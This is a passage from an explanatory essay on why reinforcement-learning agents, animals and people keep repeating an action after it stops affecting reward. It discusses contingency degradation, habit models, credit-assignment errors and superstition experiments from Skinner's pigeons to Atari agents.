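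Old data can also hold an agent back when new data are plentiful. Many agents store past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026), an agent learned to make a simulated body walk, and Yang then halved the strength of the body's motors. A copy of the agent that simply kept training averaged a score of 173 between 30,000 and 90,000 frames after the change. Another copy, which discarded all but the newest 10,000 of about 150,000 steps in its buffer, averaged 467 over the same period. Doubling gravity gave a similar result.

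When Yang raised gravity by only half, however, the copy that kept its old data recovered on its own to a score of about 900, while the copy that discarded data levelled off at about 716. Much of what the agent had learned was still true. Keeping old experience is therefore reasonable when the change is small but bad when it is large. The evidence is narrow, since all the runs came from one trained model on one task. Weakened motors still move the body, so the link between action and effect was at most partly degraded. Yang also measured the agent's score rather than how often it repeated any particular action.

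### Noticing that the link has gone

An agent could also treat the state of the link as something to infer. Suppose it starts out thinking there is a 1 per cent chance that the link is broken, and that the action never succeeds if it is. If the action used to work half the time, each failure doubles the odds that the link is broken. Those odds start at 1 to 99, so it takes 7 failures in a row before the link is more likely broken than intact. If the action used to work one time in twenty, each failure multiplies the odds by only 1/0.95, and it takes about 90 failures in a row. An observer who knew that the link was broken would find 80 failed attempts obsessive, but the agent would still be right to think that the link was probably intact.

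It can make sense for an agent to keep trying even when the action has probably stopped working. Suppose a success is worth 1, each attempt carries a penalty of 0.02, and the action used to work half the time. After 7 failures, the chance that it still works is about 44 per cent, so another attempt has an expected reward of about 0.22, eleven times the penalty. Trying again stops being worthwhile only after 12 failures, or later if a success would show that many more were available. If there is no penalty, it never stops being worthwhile. The same reasoning applies to retrying a tool that may have a temporary fault.

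An agent that always presses, however, would never detect free rewards, because a press brings a reward with probability 0.9 whether the link is intact or broken. A wait brings a reward with probability 0.1 if the link is intact and 0.9 if rewards are free, so each rewarded wait multiplies the odds that rewards are free by 9. Three in a row raise a 1 per cent suspicion to 88 per cent. An agent that waits on one trial in twenty would usually detect free rewards in about 60 trials, far sooner than the agent that averages its rewards.

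The detectors that engineers have built for changed environments can also miss free rewards. Yang's agent has a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and the detector raises an alarm when prediction errors rise abruptly above their recent average. In three runs with doubled gravity, it did so 200 to 1,000 frames after the change, with no false alarms beforehand. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) describes a simpler check for agents that have finished training, which flags any large gap between predicted and actual observations and rewards. Either method should catch a button that stops working. But when rewards become free, an agent that always presses still gets one 90 per cent of the time, as it predicts, so there is no new error to detect.

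People seem to judge whether they have control by comparing two sets of predictions. Ligneul, Mainen and colleagues (2022), in *Stress-sensitive inference of task controllability*, asked participants to explore a sequence of shapes in which the next shape depended either on their choice or only on the previous shape. The rule changed without warning, and there were no rewards. The researchers modelled people as comparing an "actor" model, which predicts the next shape from the current shape and the person's action, with a "spectator" model, which uses only the current shape. If the actor model predicts better, the person has control. In a group of 50, this account was right 72.1 per cent of the time about whether participants would treat the situation as controllable, against 66.5 per cent for an account with the actor model alone.

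Like the information measures described earlier, this comparison works only if the person varies what they do. *Active disambiguation guides inferring controllability and cause in social interactions* (Spiering, Trier and colleagues, 2025) found that people sometimes create this variation on purpose. Its 67 participants played simple games and received a single score that combined their own performance with another player's, and they had to work out how much each contributed. Some deliberately played very badly to see what the score would be without their contribution. They did this when they were uncertain, and it reduced their uncertainty.

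Suppose each press subtracts 0.2 from the agent's reward. If the link is intact, waiting one step to test it forgoes 0.6 on average. If rewards have become free, discovering this saves 0.2 on every remaining step. An agent with a 1 per cent suspicion that rewards are free would need to expect roughly 300 more steps for the test to be worthwhile, even if a single wait settled the question. On a shorter task, the agent that maximises its expected reward presses throughout and never finds out whether rewards have become free.

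This leaves the agents that act most with the worst information. *Illusions of causality*, a review of research on false causal beliefs, gives the example of a tribe's rain dance. The more often the tribe danced, the more often rain happened to follow. In *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control*, 100 people decided whether to give a medicine to fictitious patients whose recovery didn't depend on it. Those who gave it more often believed more strongly that it worked (r = 0.418). Causation could run either way, since people who believe in a medicine have reason to give it.

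### Beliefs about control

How readily an agent should test its own influence depends on what it expects to find. Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan, in *Psychiatry*, express this as a prior, a belief that the agent holds before seeing any evidence, about how consistent the results of an action are. After an agent has tried action a N(a) times and received reward r on N(r,a) of them, it predicts reward r with probability

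$$P(r \mid a) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + N(a)}\,B(r) + \frac{N(r,a)}{\alpha + N(a)}$$

B(r) assigns every reward the same probability, and α sets how much weight that guess keeps as evidence comes in. When α is near zero, the agent expects an action to keep producing the rewards it has produced so far, which Huys and colleagues count as high control. When α is very large, the agent expects every reward to be equally likely after any action, whatever it has seen.

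They illustrate the consequences with a slot machine that pays between 1 and 5. It has paid 2 twice and 4 three times, an average of 3.2. An untried machine has an expected payout of 3. With one pull left, the agent should stay with the familiar machine whatever its prior. With two or more, an agent that believes in high control should try the new machine, because a good first result would probably repeat. An agent that believes in low control should stay, because a good first result would be little evidence about the next. The agent that believes in high control would discover free rewards much sooner, though both act correctly given their beliefs.

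*Internality and the internalisation of failure* argues that uncontrollable environments are not worth exploring, because an agent can't reliably exploit what it finds. The same reasoning can also keep a subject passive. In the learned-helplessness experiments that Huys and colleagues describe, one rat could turn a wheel to end electric shocks and its yoked partner could not. Both then moved to a box where they could end the shock by running to the other side, but only the yoked rats failed to learn to escape. They had carried over a belief that was no longer true. *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour* reports something similar in people, whose expectations about whether a costly action would succeed were fairly stable across two tasks and two occasions.

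However, someone who correctly registers a loss of control might respond more. According to *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, people weigh two ways of predicting reward, one based on the cue alone and the other on the cue and their response to it. The less control they have, the more they should rely on the simpler, cue-based prediction. Cues that promise reward tend to provoke action, and participants' bias towards responding was stronger when reward was less controllable.

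Huys and colleagues acknowledge that consistency only roughly measures control. If every action reliably leads to the same result, each action is consistent but the agent controls nothing. This happens when reward arrives on every step whatever the agent does, so an agent with this prior alone would rate its control as high. To detect its lack of control, it would also need to compare its actions with one another, as in Ligneul and colleagues' account.

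### Policies that never met a broken link

So far the agents have been able to learn or infer something during the test. A policy with frozen weights can do this only if it acquired the ability in training, and the training reward may not have favored that ability. Suppose the button worked in every training episode. One policy always presses it, while another tracks its recent results and would stop after a long run of failures. Such runs almost never occur while the button works, so the two policies behave alike and earn the same reward. Whether training produces an agent that can respond to a broken link then depends on incidental details such as the network's structure and starting weights.

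When rewards become free, an agent can only find out by waiting now and then to check whether pressing still matters, and training selects against this. If pressing always matters during training and carries no penalty, each wait loses the agent 0.8 in reward, so an optimiser will remove the waiting.

On this reading, persistence shows that the link never broke in the agent's training environment. The policy may not represent the link at all, just as a thermostat doesn't represent whether the heater is plugged in. It need not falsely believe that pressing works, or have become insensitive to results through repetition. Varying the link during training fixes this, because a policy with memory then gets more reward by tracking it. If an agent trained with the button broken in some episodes learns to stop pressing when the button is broken, the original agent persisted more because of its training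 conditions than because the learning algorithm generally tends to form habits.

### Does retraining count as adapting?

The thermostat example comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which proposes that agents are "systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the ..." differently. This definition is very close to a degradation test. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

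Their main example is a mouse on ice with one square on each side. It slides in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and in the opposite direction otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it the cheese with probability 0.3. To find out whether the mouse is an agent, the experimenter changes how slippery the ice is, lets the mouse learn of the change, and checks whether its rule for choosing changes. If the ice usually sends it in the opposite direction, a mouse that wants cheese should start choosing left.

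In this example, the informative change is a reversal, which corresponds to omission. If the ice instead sends the mouse either way with equal probability, both choices win the cheese half the time and ΔP is zero. Kenton and colleagues assume that an agent facing equally good rules picks whichever comes first in a fixed order, which prevents "unmotivated switches". If going right comes first, the mouse keeps going right, and it is still an agent by their definition. Complete degradation, the standard form of the test, is the one case in which an ideal agent may persist.

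The requirement that the mouse be aware of the change also matters. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made before an agent settles on its policy from changes made afterwards, to which it cannot respond. If the mouse learns only between episodes, a change to the ice in a single episode comes after its policy is settled, so its failure to adjust is not evidence either way about whether it is an agent.

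They also distinguish what an agent values for its own sake from what it values as a means. If the experimenter disconnects the mouse's position from the cheese, a mouse that cares only about cheese stops adjusting to the ice. A mouse that kept adjusting would evidently care where it ended up. Under free reward, the button still lights up when the agent presses it, and the agent might have come to value the light. It would then keep pressing because pressing still achieves something it wants. An experimenter could check this by changing which action turns on the light.

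The definition has the awkward consequence that a trained policy, once frozen, is generally not an agent. A thermostat does not adjust if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. In reinforcement learning, they likewise count the training process as an agent, because it would produce a different policy in a different environment.

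There is a good argument for counting retraining as part of a system's response to a broken link. Much of a simple system's fit to its goal comes from the process that made it, which a study of the finished policy alone will miss. But if retraining counts, a finished policy can fail a degradation test even though the larger system is sensitive to contingency. Successful retraining also doesn't show that the deployed policy will respond to a broken link, which is usually what matters to people who rely on the agent.

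Retraining can also mean either starting from scratch or continuing from the existing policy. With free rewards and a cost for pressing, an agent trained from scratch would soon learn to wait, while one that continues from p = 0.99 might take thousands of updates to get there. Kenton and colleagues measure a policy after learning has converged, which strictly would take infinitely many games, so both agents would count as adapting. A degradation test has a fixed length, so a slow learner can fail it and still satisfy their definition, which concerns whether a system would eventually change.

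The distinction between a fixed policy and one still in training is less clear in some recent systems, which can adapt to what their actions do without changing their weights. In *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026), a language model with fixed weights experiments on a business database. It changes a field in a record, looks for changes it did not make, and writes down rules about what causes what. It can revise or retire a rule when the database starts to behave differently. In a second stage, it answers questions from the finished rules and can no longer experiment, so it could not detect a link that broke at that point or adapt to it.

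### Where the excuses run out

These arguments justify persistence only while acting carries no penalty or the evidence is missing. When an action is penalized and the agent's own experience plainly shows that it is useless, continuing is a failure of some kind, even if the mechanism is well understood. There is no good reason for a saturated policy to keep pressing for thousands of trials when it loses 0.2 per press. Its update formula explains why it is slow to stop, but the slowness is a defect in this case. Yang's agent is another example. The detector found the change in gravity within 1,000 frames using a signal that the agent already computed, while the copy that ignored the signal was still performing badly tens of thousands of frames later.

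An experimenter can rule out both indifference and missing evidence as explanations for persistence. Molinero and colleagues ruled out indifference by making people lose money when they pressed, and their participants cut back sharply. To supply the missing evidence, the experimenter can force the agent to wait on some trials, provided it can learn from them, or show it what happens when a copy waits. The experimenter can then calculate how long a given agent should persist. For the button with free rewards, a penalty of 0.2 per press, and a forced wait on one trial in twenty, an agent that infers the state of the link should usually stop within about 60 trials, and one that averages its rewards at a rate of 0.1 should stop within about 280. If either is still pressing after 2,000 trials, indifference and missing evidence can't explain it.

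## When is persistence a habit?

An agent that is still pressing after 2,000 trials, despite losing reward each time and having plain evidence of the loss, may be acting out of habit. The best support for this interpretation comes from models with a built-in habit mechanism. Because we know what drives each press in such a model, we can see how a habit behaves when the link between pressing and reward breaks, and whether an agent without a habit would behave differently.

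### Habits that ignore reward

Computational models often equate habits with model-free learning, in which an agent raises or lowers its estimate of an action's value according to the rewards that follow it. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* objects that this kind of learning is driven entirely by outcomes, whereas a habit is supposed to be independent of them. When a button stops producing rewards, a model-free agent lowers its estimate of the value of pressing it and eventually stops.

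In *Habits without values* (2019), Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed an alternative model in which an action becomes habitual through repetition alone, even if it never brought a reward. The model has a habit controller, a goal-directed controller and a rule that divides influence between them.

The habit controller keeps a strength H for each action in each situation. *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* writes out an update of this kind:

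$$H(\text{chosen}) \leftarrow H(\text{chosen}) + \alpha\,[1 - H(\text{chosen})]$$

$$H(\text{other}) \leftarrow H(\text{other}) + \alpha\,[0 - H(\text{other})]$$

The chosen action's strength, H, moves towards 1 and the other action's towards 0, at a rate set by α. If H for pressing starts at 0.5 and α is 0.001, it reaches 0.55 after 100 presses in a row, 0.82 after 1,000 and 0.93 after 2,000. These values would be the same if no press had ever been rewarded, because the update does not depend on reward.

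The goal-directed controller does learn from reward, and estimates how much each action is worth. It dominates early in training because the habit strengths are still nearly equal. If it learns that pressing brings reward, it presses often. The habit controller counts every press, whichever controller caused it, so goal-directed behaviour gradually becomes habitual.

The model's third part, the arbitration rule, compares how much each controller's ratings vary across actions. According to *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues, 2024), the rule gives more weight to the goal-directed controller when the actions differ greatly in their outcomes, and to the habit controller when they differ greatly in habit strength. The agent then chooses using the weighted combination of the two sets of ratings.

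*Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, a later book chapter by Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, simulates an agent in which a goal-directed controller and a habit controller work together. The simulation rewarded action A half the time and action B never, then swapped the two after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed controller soon learned that B was now better. The habit controller kept favouring A long after the swap, until the agent had been choosing B fairly consistently. Until then, every choice of A, including those caused by the habit, strengthened the habit again.

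The two actions differed in value as much after the swap as before, which helped the goal-directed controller regain its influence. But if free rewards make waiting as rewarding as pressing, the goal-directed ratings of the two actions converge and the arbitration rule shifts control towards habit. The model therefore predicts that an agent will rely most on habit when its choice of action no longer affects its reward.

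That prediction fits some evidence from animals. Miller and colleagues note that habits form slowly on schedules where reward rises in proportion to pressing. They form very quickly on variable-interval schedules, where a reward becomes available after an unpredictable delay and extra pressing earns little more. Repetition alone would not explain the difference.

### A default that the agent is penalised for leaving

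*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* derives something like a habit from a principle of data compression. Under this principle, the best model of some data minimises the length of the model's description plus the length of whatever it leaves unexplained. Here the data are the agent's choices. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024) published the paper's successor, *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*.

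The agent consists of two recurrent neural networks, meaning networks that carry information from one step to the next. They have the same size and receive the same inputs. The control network, with policy π, chooses the actions. The default network, with policy π₀, learns to predict what the control network will do, while noise in its weights limits how complicated its predictions can be. Training maximises

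$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \lambda\,[L(\pi_0) + L(\pi \mid \pi_0)]$$

The first term is the expected reward. L(π₀) measures the complexity of the default network, L(π|π₀) measures how far the control network departs from it, and λ sets the weight of both penalties. The control network always determines the action, but the objective penalises it for departing from the default. No separate mechanism arbitrates between the two networks.

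In the simulated experiment, pressing a lever had a 50% chance of earning a reward of 1, and the alternative, called leisure, always earned 0.1. Training lasted between 100 and 2,000 trials. The researchers then stopped rewarding presses, trained the agent for another 750 trials and recorded its probability of pressing at the end. The longer the first phase, the more likely the agent was to keep pressing. Removing the default network weakened this effect.

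A short calculation shows how the default can hold the agent back. In the simulation the penalty on departing from the default had a weight of 0.1. If we hold the default fixed, the control network's best policy is

$$\frac{\pi(\text{press})}{\pi(\text{leisure})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{press})}{\pi_0(\text{leisure})} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(\text{press}) - Q(\text{leisure})}{0.1}\right)$$

where Q is the average reward for each choice. Once presses stop paying, leisure is better by 0.1, so the odds of pressing should be 2.7 times lower than the default's. After brief training the default might still be close to an even split, and the control network would settle at 27 per cent. If long training has brought the default to 95 per cent, the control network's best policy is to press 87 per cent of the time. The default then drifts down towards the control network, which loosens its hold, and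 pressing declines by degrees.

By this objective, the agent that presses 87 per cent of the time is not making a mistake, because it loses a little reward but avoids a larger penalty. The penalty is useful because a compressed record of past behaviour can speed up later learning. In a grid of rooms, an agent with a compressed default found the shortest route to new goals in fewer trials than one without the complexity penalty. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* describes degradation after long training as an adversarial case, in which a bias that helps on average does harm.

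Other simulations give better grounds for calling the default network a habit system. In one, a cue told the agent which of two places to go to, and one place was the goal in 90 per cent of episodes. The complete agent followed the cue, but when the researchers removed the control network, the default network went to the more frequent goal whatever the cue. In another, the agent chose between two options whose chances of giving a reward drifted over time. Like rats, it tended to repeat its earlier choices even after the analysis had accounted for reward. An agent trained only to maximise reward did not show this tendency.

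On another task, which researchers use to separate planning from model-free learning, Moskovitz and colleagues found the expected division of labour between the two networks only with carefully chosen settings. Across a wider range of settings, either network could end up planning, learning model-free or repeating its previous actions. A researcher who finds that the default network caused a press therefore still has to check what that network learned before calling the press a habit.

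### Extinction under another name

Both versions of the work define contingency degradation as reward that arrives whether or not the agent acts, but the "degradation" condition in the methods of *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* is extinction. Pressing never produces a reward and leisure still produces 0.1, so the large reward has disappeared from the task. The methods also include an omission condition, in which leisure sometimes brings the large reward as a bonus. The table compares both conditions with a free-reward schedule that uses the same reward amounts.

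| Schedule | Press pays | Leisure pays | Average advantage of pressing | ΔP for the reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 half the time | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| "Degradation" as simulated | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Omission as simulated | 0 | 0.1 or 1.1, equally often | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Free reward, for comparison | 1 half the time | 0.1 or 1.1, equally often | −0.1 | 0 |

The earlier model probably has the same problem. According to the methods, the task set-up comes from *Habits without values*, and a caption in the 2024 paper describes that model's lever-pressing as persisting "after reward is discontinued". The chapter's swap of A and B is no closer to free reward, because choosing A after the swap means giving up the reward B would have brought.

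The simulation therefore shows that long training makes the agent slower to give up an action that no longer produces reward, but not that the agent would ignore free rewards of the kind Hammond used. This agent could easily do one without the other, because both networks receive the previous action and the previous reward as inputs. Under extinction, those inputs soon include long runs of unrewarded presses, which were rare in training, whereas under free reward the inputs after each press would look the same as they did in training.

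In one respect, though, extinction strengthens the case that persistence is a habit. Pressing is worse than leisure by 0.1, so the agent would gain by stopping, and every press gives it evidence that pressing no longer produces a reward. Neither indifference nor missing information can explain why the heavily trained agent kept pressing.

The size of the loss should matter too. In the omission condition, pressing is worse by 0.6, so the best rate of pressing under the formula above is below 5 per cent, even with a default of 95. A habit of this kind gives way when the loss is large enough, provided the control network has had time to learn how large it is.

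### The same result without a habit system

Habit theorists look for persistence that grows with training as the signature of a habit. But a policy-gradient agent with a single set of preferences also persists more after longer training, because its updates shrink as its policy becomes more deterministic.

Suppose such an agent starts out pressing half the time in the press-or-leisure task, and training adjusts only its preference for pressing. At any given probability of pressing, the average change in that preference is proportional to the advantage of pressing, which is 0.4 in training and −0.1 in the test. The preference therefore moves back through the same values during the test, at a quarter of the speed. The 750 test trials reverse roughly the last 187 training trials, however long training lasted.

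With a step size of 0.1, an agent trained for 100 trials ends the test pressing 30 per cent of the time. After 500 training trials it ends at 89 per cent, and after 2,000 it ends at 98 per cent, barely changed from the start of the test. The agent has no default network, habit strengths or second controller. The free-reward schedule in the table would give the same averages, because pressing is again worse by 0.1.

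Not every learner behaves like this. An agent that moves a running estimate a tenth of the way towards each reward would value pressing at about 0.5 after either 100 or 2,000 trials. Once presses stopped producing rewards, the estimate would fall below the 0.1 reward for leisure after about 16 presses, however long the agent had trained. A training-length effect therefore shows that further training kept changing the agent after its behaviour had stopped visibly improving, and a growing habit is only one possible cause.

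*A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* uses one reinforcement-learning model to simulate outcome devaluation tests after 1 to 40 training sessions.

Saturation may also explain part of the training-length effect in the minimum-description-length agent, but the default network evidently contributed. The control network learns by policy gradient, so some saturation is likely, although its optimiser, Adam, should offset part of the slowdown by enlarging its steps when recent updates have been small. The better evidence comes from removing the default network, which weakened the effect. If saturation were the whole explanation, removing the default should have made little difference. It might even have strengthened the effect, since early in training a default close to an even split restrains the control network from becoming too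 certain. Saturation is the obvious candidate for the part of the effect that remained.

A defender of the habit reading could call a saturated policy a habit because it maps situations to actions, rewards have strengthened that mapping, and it chooses without predicting the outcome. This use of the word is consistent, but it makes the degradation test pointless, because the policy already fit that description after ten trials of training, when it would still have adjusted quickly. Persistence then measures how far the preferences have moved. It doesn't show a shift from goal-directed control to habit, because the policy was never goal-directed.

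### What else a habit claim needs

The effect of training length on habit is uncertain even in people, whom the theory was meant to cover. Molinero and colleagues did not find it after three days of practice. *Cortical glutamate and GABA are related to compulsive behaviour* had treated three two-minute blocks as enough to induce habits. Attributing an artificial agent's persistence to habit requires evidence that distinguishes habit from a saturated policy.

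One way to test whether persistence is a habit is to make an agent press 2,000 times while pressing and waiting bring the same reward, then let it choose freely. In Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's model, the forced presses raise the habit strength to 0.93, and the agent should then favour pressing. On average, those trials do not shift a policy-gradient agent towards either action. The default network would not acquire a habit either, because it learns to match the control network's probabilities, which forced presses leave unchanged.

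Recent modelling of people and animals gives some support to the idea that repetition forms habits. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* finds that human participants learned habitual sequences through repetition alone, and that habit strength varied with the number of repetitions. In *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain*, Collingwood (2025) compared models that learn from reward with models that learn from the difference between the action taken and the action that habit predicted. The action-based models better explained dopamine signals from one part of the mouse striatum and how most human participants responded under time limits.

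It is not settled whether unrewarded repetition builds habits. Pérez and Dickinson's *A theory of actions and habits* proposes a model in which reinforcement that closely follows an action builds habit strength. If the model is right, unrewarded repetition should produce little or no habit, and an agent could fail the forced-press test and still have habits. A habit built this way would also be harder to tell from a saturated policy, since reward strengthens both.

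To help test whether persistence is a habit, an experimenter could train two copies of an agent for the same number of presses, one on a schedule where pressing makes a large difference to reward and the other on a schedule where it makes a small difference. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's arbitration rule gives habit more influence in the second copy, which should then persist longer. Under policy-gradient learning, the second copy should instead stop sooner, because a smaller advantage builds a weaker preference for pressing.

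Decision time offers another kind of evidence. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the brain contains an arbitrator, and propose a model without one. In their model, preferences for possible actions build up until one reaches a threshold. Goals determine how fast each preference grows, while habits determine where it starts. A strong habit starts close to the threshold, so the agent acts quickly and goals have less time to affect the choice. If the model is right, goal-directed corrections should be slow, and time pressure should bring the old action back.

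Response time can indicate habit in some networks. The minimum-description-length agent also performed the Stroop task, in which a person must name the colour of a word that spells a different colour. The researchers presented each word up to five times, until the network was certain enough to respond. It needed more presentations when the correct response conflicted with its default. A simple policy network computes every choice in a single pass and takes the same time for each, so its response time can't be used to detect habit.

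The most direct evidence that persistence is a habit would be a separate pathway in the network that favours the old action and whose removal restores the agent's sensitivity to the broken link between action and reward. The researchers who removed the default network knew where to look because they had designed it. In an ordinary trained network, nobody knows in advance whether such a pathway exists.

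Rigid behaviour in a large network is not enough to suggest a habit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested agents trained on 15 Atari games on modified, often easier versions. People who had learned the originals adapted easily, while the agents' scores fell on most of the simplified games. Some agents that represented the screen as objects and chose actions with decision trees lost less than 30 per cent on nine of the games, so how an agent represents its task affects how rigid it is. But the experiment changed the game rather than the link between one action and its result, and the agents had trained only on the original versions. The paper concludes that they had overfitted to their training tasks. To test the same agents for habit, an experimenter could save copies at several stages of training, disable one useful action in each, and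 let them all continue learning.

Agents with explicit habit systems would be easier to examine. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) combines several systems of behavioural control to simulate human daily life in realistic 3D environments. In an agent like this, the experimenter can inspect the systems directly instead of inferring the source of an action from behaviour. If the goal-directed system no longer favours pressing but the habit system still does, the agent is persisting out of habit. If both still favour pressing, the goal-directed system has not yet learned that the link between pressing and reward is broken, or has learned the wrong cause of the reward.

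## When does an agent persist because it credits the wrong action?

An agent that learns from what came before a reward can make a credit error, which means crediting an action that preceded the reward but did not produce it. If an experimenter then makes the reward independent of that action, nothing changes for the agent, because the reward never depended on it. Psychologists call behaviour that results from a credit error superstitious, whether or not the subject holds any belief about it.

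### Pigeons fed on a timer

B. F. Skinner's *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948) describes a free-reward experiment on eight pigeons with no earlier training. Skinner kept each bird at 75 per cent of its well-fed weight and put it in a cage for a few minutes a day, where a clock gave it access to food every 15 seconds whatever it was doing. Six developed distinct routines. One turned anticlockwise around the cage, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads like pendulums.

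Skinner proposed that food strengthens whatever the bird happens to be doing when the food arrives. The bird then does it more often, so the next food is more likely to coincide with the same action and strengthen it further. An established routine could last a long time. One bird hopped from side to side while food came once a minute. When Skinner stopped the food, it hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped. The hopping returned when he resumed the timed feeding. But after he extinguished the hopping a second time and resumed feeding again, the bird began walking around the cage and never went back to hopping, as one might expect if chance selects the routine.

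Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, watched four pigeons more closely as they received free food, either every 12 seconds or at varying intervals that averaged 8 seconds. An observer logged each bird's activities by pressing buttons. Just after eating, the birds turned in circles, flapped or paced, and these activities rarely coincided with food. Later in the interval, all four came to peck, mostly at the wall that held the food hopper, and they usually continued until the food arrived.

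Skinner's account does not fit what the birds did before they started pecking. In the first few sessions, three of the four spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening, so food followed that action more often than any other. Accidental reward should have entrenched it, but the birds abruptly stopped doing it and began pecking. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions without having pecked in any earlier one, and a reward cannot strengthen an action that has not yet occurred. Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that food makes pigeons peck, and that when food comes at predictable times, they start to peck before it arrives, although they conceded that this did not explain every case.

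In the first experiment of *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (Timberlake and Lucas, 1985), four pigeons behaved almost identically. They stepped from side to side along the hopper wall, bobbing their heads and bumping the wall with their breasts, but did not peck it. If chance pairings with food had produced these movements, different birds should have developed different routines. Timberlake and Lucas attributed the movements to the way pigeons naturally look for food. When they moved the hopper to the floor of a large chamber, the birds circled it as if foraging on the ground. In *Upon Further Reflection*, Skinner was still "quite sure" of his observation and maintained that the form of each bird's ritual was unpredictable.

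The critics have the better explanation of where the movements come from. Their case is weaker against the idea that accidental rewards can maintain an action the animal has already learned, which is what matters in a degradation test. Timberlake and Lucas themselves cite experiments in which animals kept behaving as if their actions earned food after the contingency was removed. But those animals may have had nothing to gain by stopping, so their persistence does not establish that they credited the wrong action.

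### How a learning algorithm credits the wrong action

A reinforcement-learning agent that starts from random weights has no natural way of looking for food, but it can still make the mistake that Skinner described. Many learning programs keep an eligibility trace, a record of recent actions that fades at every step. When a reward arrives, the program credits each action in proportion to what remains of its trace. An action taken k steps before the reward gets a credit of

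$$(\gamma\lambda)^k$$

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes distant rewards count for less, and λ sets how fast the trace fades. Both lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose γλ is 0.9, and an agent presses a button that delivers a reward five steps later, whatever the agent does in the meantime. Two steps before the reward, the agent happens to spin round. The press receives 0.9⁵ = 0.59 credit and the spin 0.9² = 0.81, so the irrelevant action gets more credit than the one that caused the reward. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (Schubert, 2022) attributes such errors to using time as a stand-in for relevance, which works badly when rewards are delayed.

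The error averages out if the agent's behaviour varies. If it spins half the time and stands still the other half, standing still also gets a credit of 0.81, and the two actions end up with the same estimated value. Pressing gets less credit than either, but not pressing gets none, because no reward follows it. Because the agent chooses between actions available at the same moment, it comes to prefer pressing to not pressing, but it does not come to prefer spinning to standing still.

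Suppose the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. All its estimates start at zero, and each reward of 1 moves an action's estimate towards 1 by a tenth of that action's credit. If the agent happens to spin before the first reward, its estimate for spinning rises to 0.081 while standing still stays at zero. It therefore spins again the next time, and every later reward raises the estimate further. Because the agent never stands still at that moment, it never observes that the reward would have come anyway. Its estimate was wrong from the start, unlike one that has gone stale for lack of exploration.

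An agent can correct the error by varying its actions a little, but only as slowly as it corrects an out-of-date estimate. If it stands still on one occasion in twenty, its estimate for standing still takes about 560 rewards to move 90 per cent of the way to the true value.

Some methods assign credit by measuring an action's relevance to the reward directly, instead of relying on time. In hindsight credit assignment, which Schubert investigates, the program estimates how likely each action was, given the outcome that followed. If the agent is no more likely to have spun when a reward followed, the spin gets no credit. These estimates depend on the agent's policy, which changes throughout training, and Schubert found that it was hard to keep the estimates up to date. The method also doesn't help with an agent that always spins, unless the experimenter sometimes forces it to stand still.

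### The agents that ran to a corner

*"Superstition" in the Network* (Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known report of superstition in artificial agents. It used actor-critic agents, in which one part of the network chooses actions and another predicts the reward to come. In the game Invest, a player collects a few coins and can hand points to one of three bankers, who disappears and later returns with more. The green banker turns 3 points into 5 after 30 time steps. The red one turns 7 into 15 after 60, so it yields twice as much profit per step.

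In all five training runs, the agent learned to collect the coins, pay the green banker, run to a far corner and wait. As soon as the banker came back, the agent ran over, paid again and returned to its corner. Waiting beside the banker would have let it reinvest sooner. The agent averaged 69.6 points, while the best of six planning programs, which could simulate the game's future, averaged 190.

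Bontrager and colleagues compare this to Skinner's pigeons. They suppose that the agent wandered off after an early payment, happened to be in the corner when the reward arrived, and learned that it needed to be there. Training gave it little reason to drop the detour, since the investment still paid off.

But they also point out that the walk took about as long as the banker did, so the agent could "embody the delay" in its movement. Agents of this type usually see only the last few frames of a game. An agent standing still cannot tell how soon the reward will come, because the fifth step of waiting looks the same as the twenty-fifth. An agent crossing the board can tell from its position. On this reading, the walk did not affect the payout but helped the agent connect it with the payment.

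The training history favours the timer explanation. The agents first learned to avoid all three bankers, because paying them brought an immediate loss. They returned to the green one only after they had found a way to predict its delayed reward. The similarity of the five runs also counts against pure accident, as it did with Timberlake and Lucas's birds. Some agents went to the top corner and others to the bottom, but they all walked roughly the same distance. This similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because every agent started on the same board and a wandering agent can easily get stuck in a corner.

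Bontrager and colleagues suggest that agents on a larger board might have learned to use the slower bankers too, as the timer interpretation predicts. Another check would be to train agents with a visible countdown. If they still went to the corner, the walk would look much more like superstition. Until someone does this, the result is a poor example of a credit error, because an action with no effect on the reward can still be useful to an agent that has no other way to keep track of time.

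### Searching the web to do arithmetic

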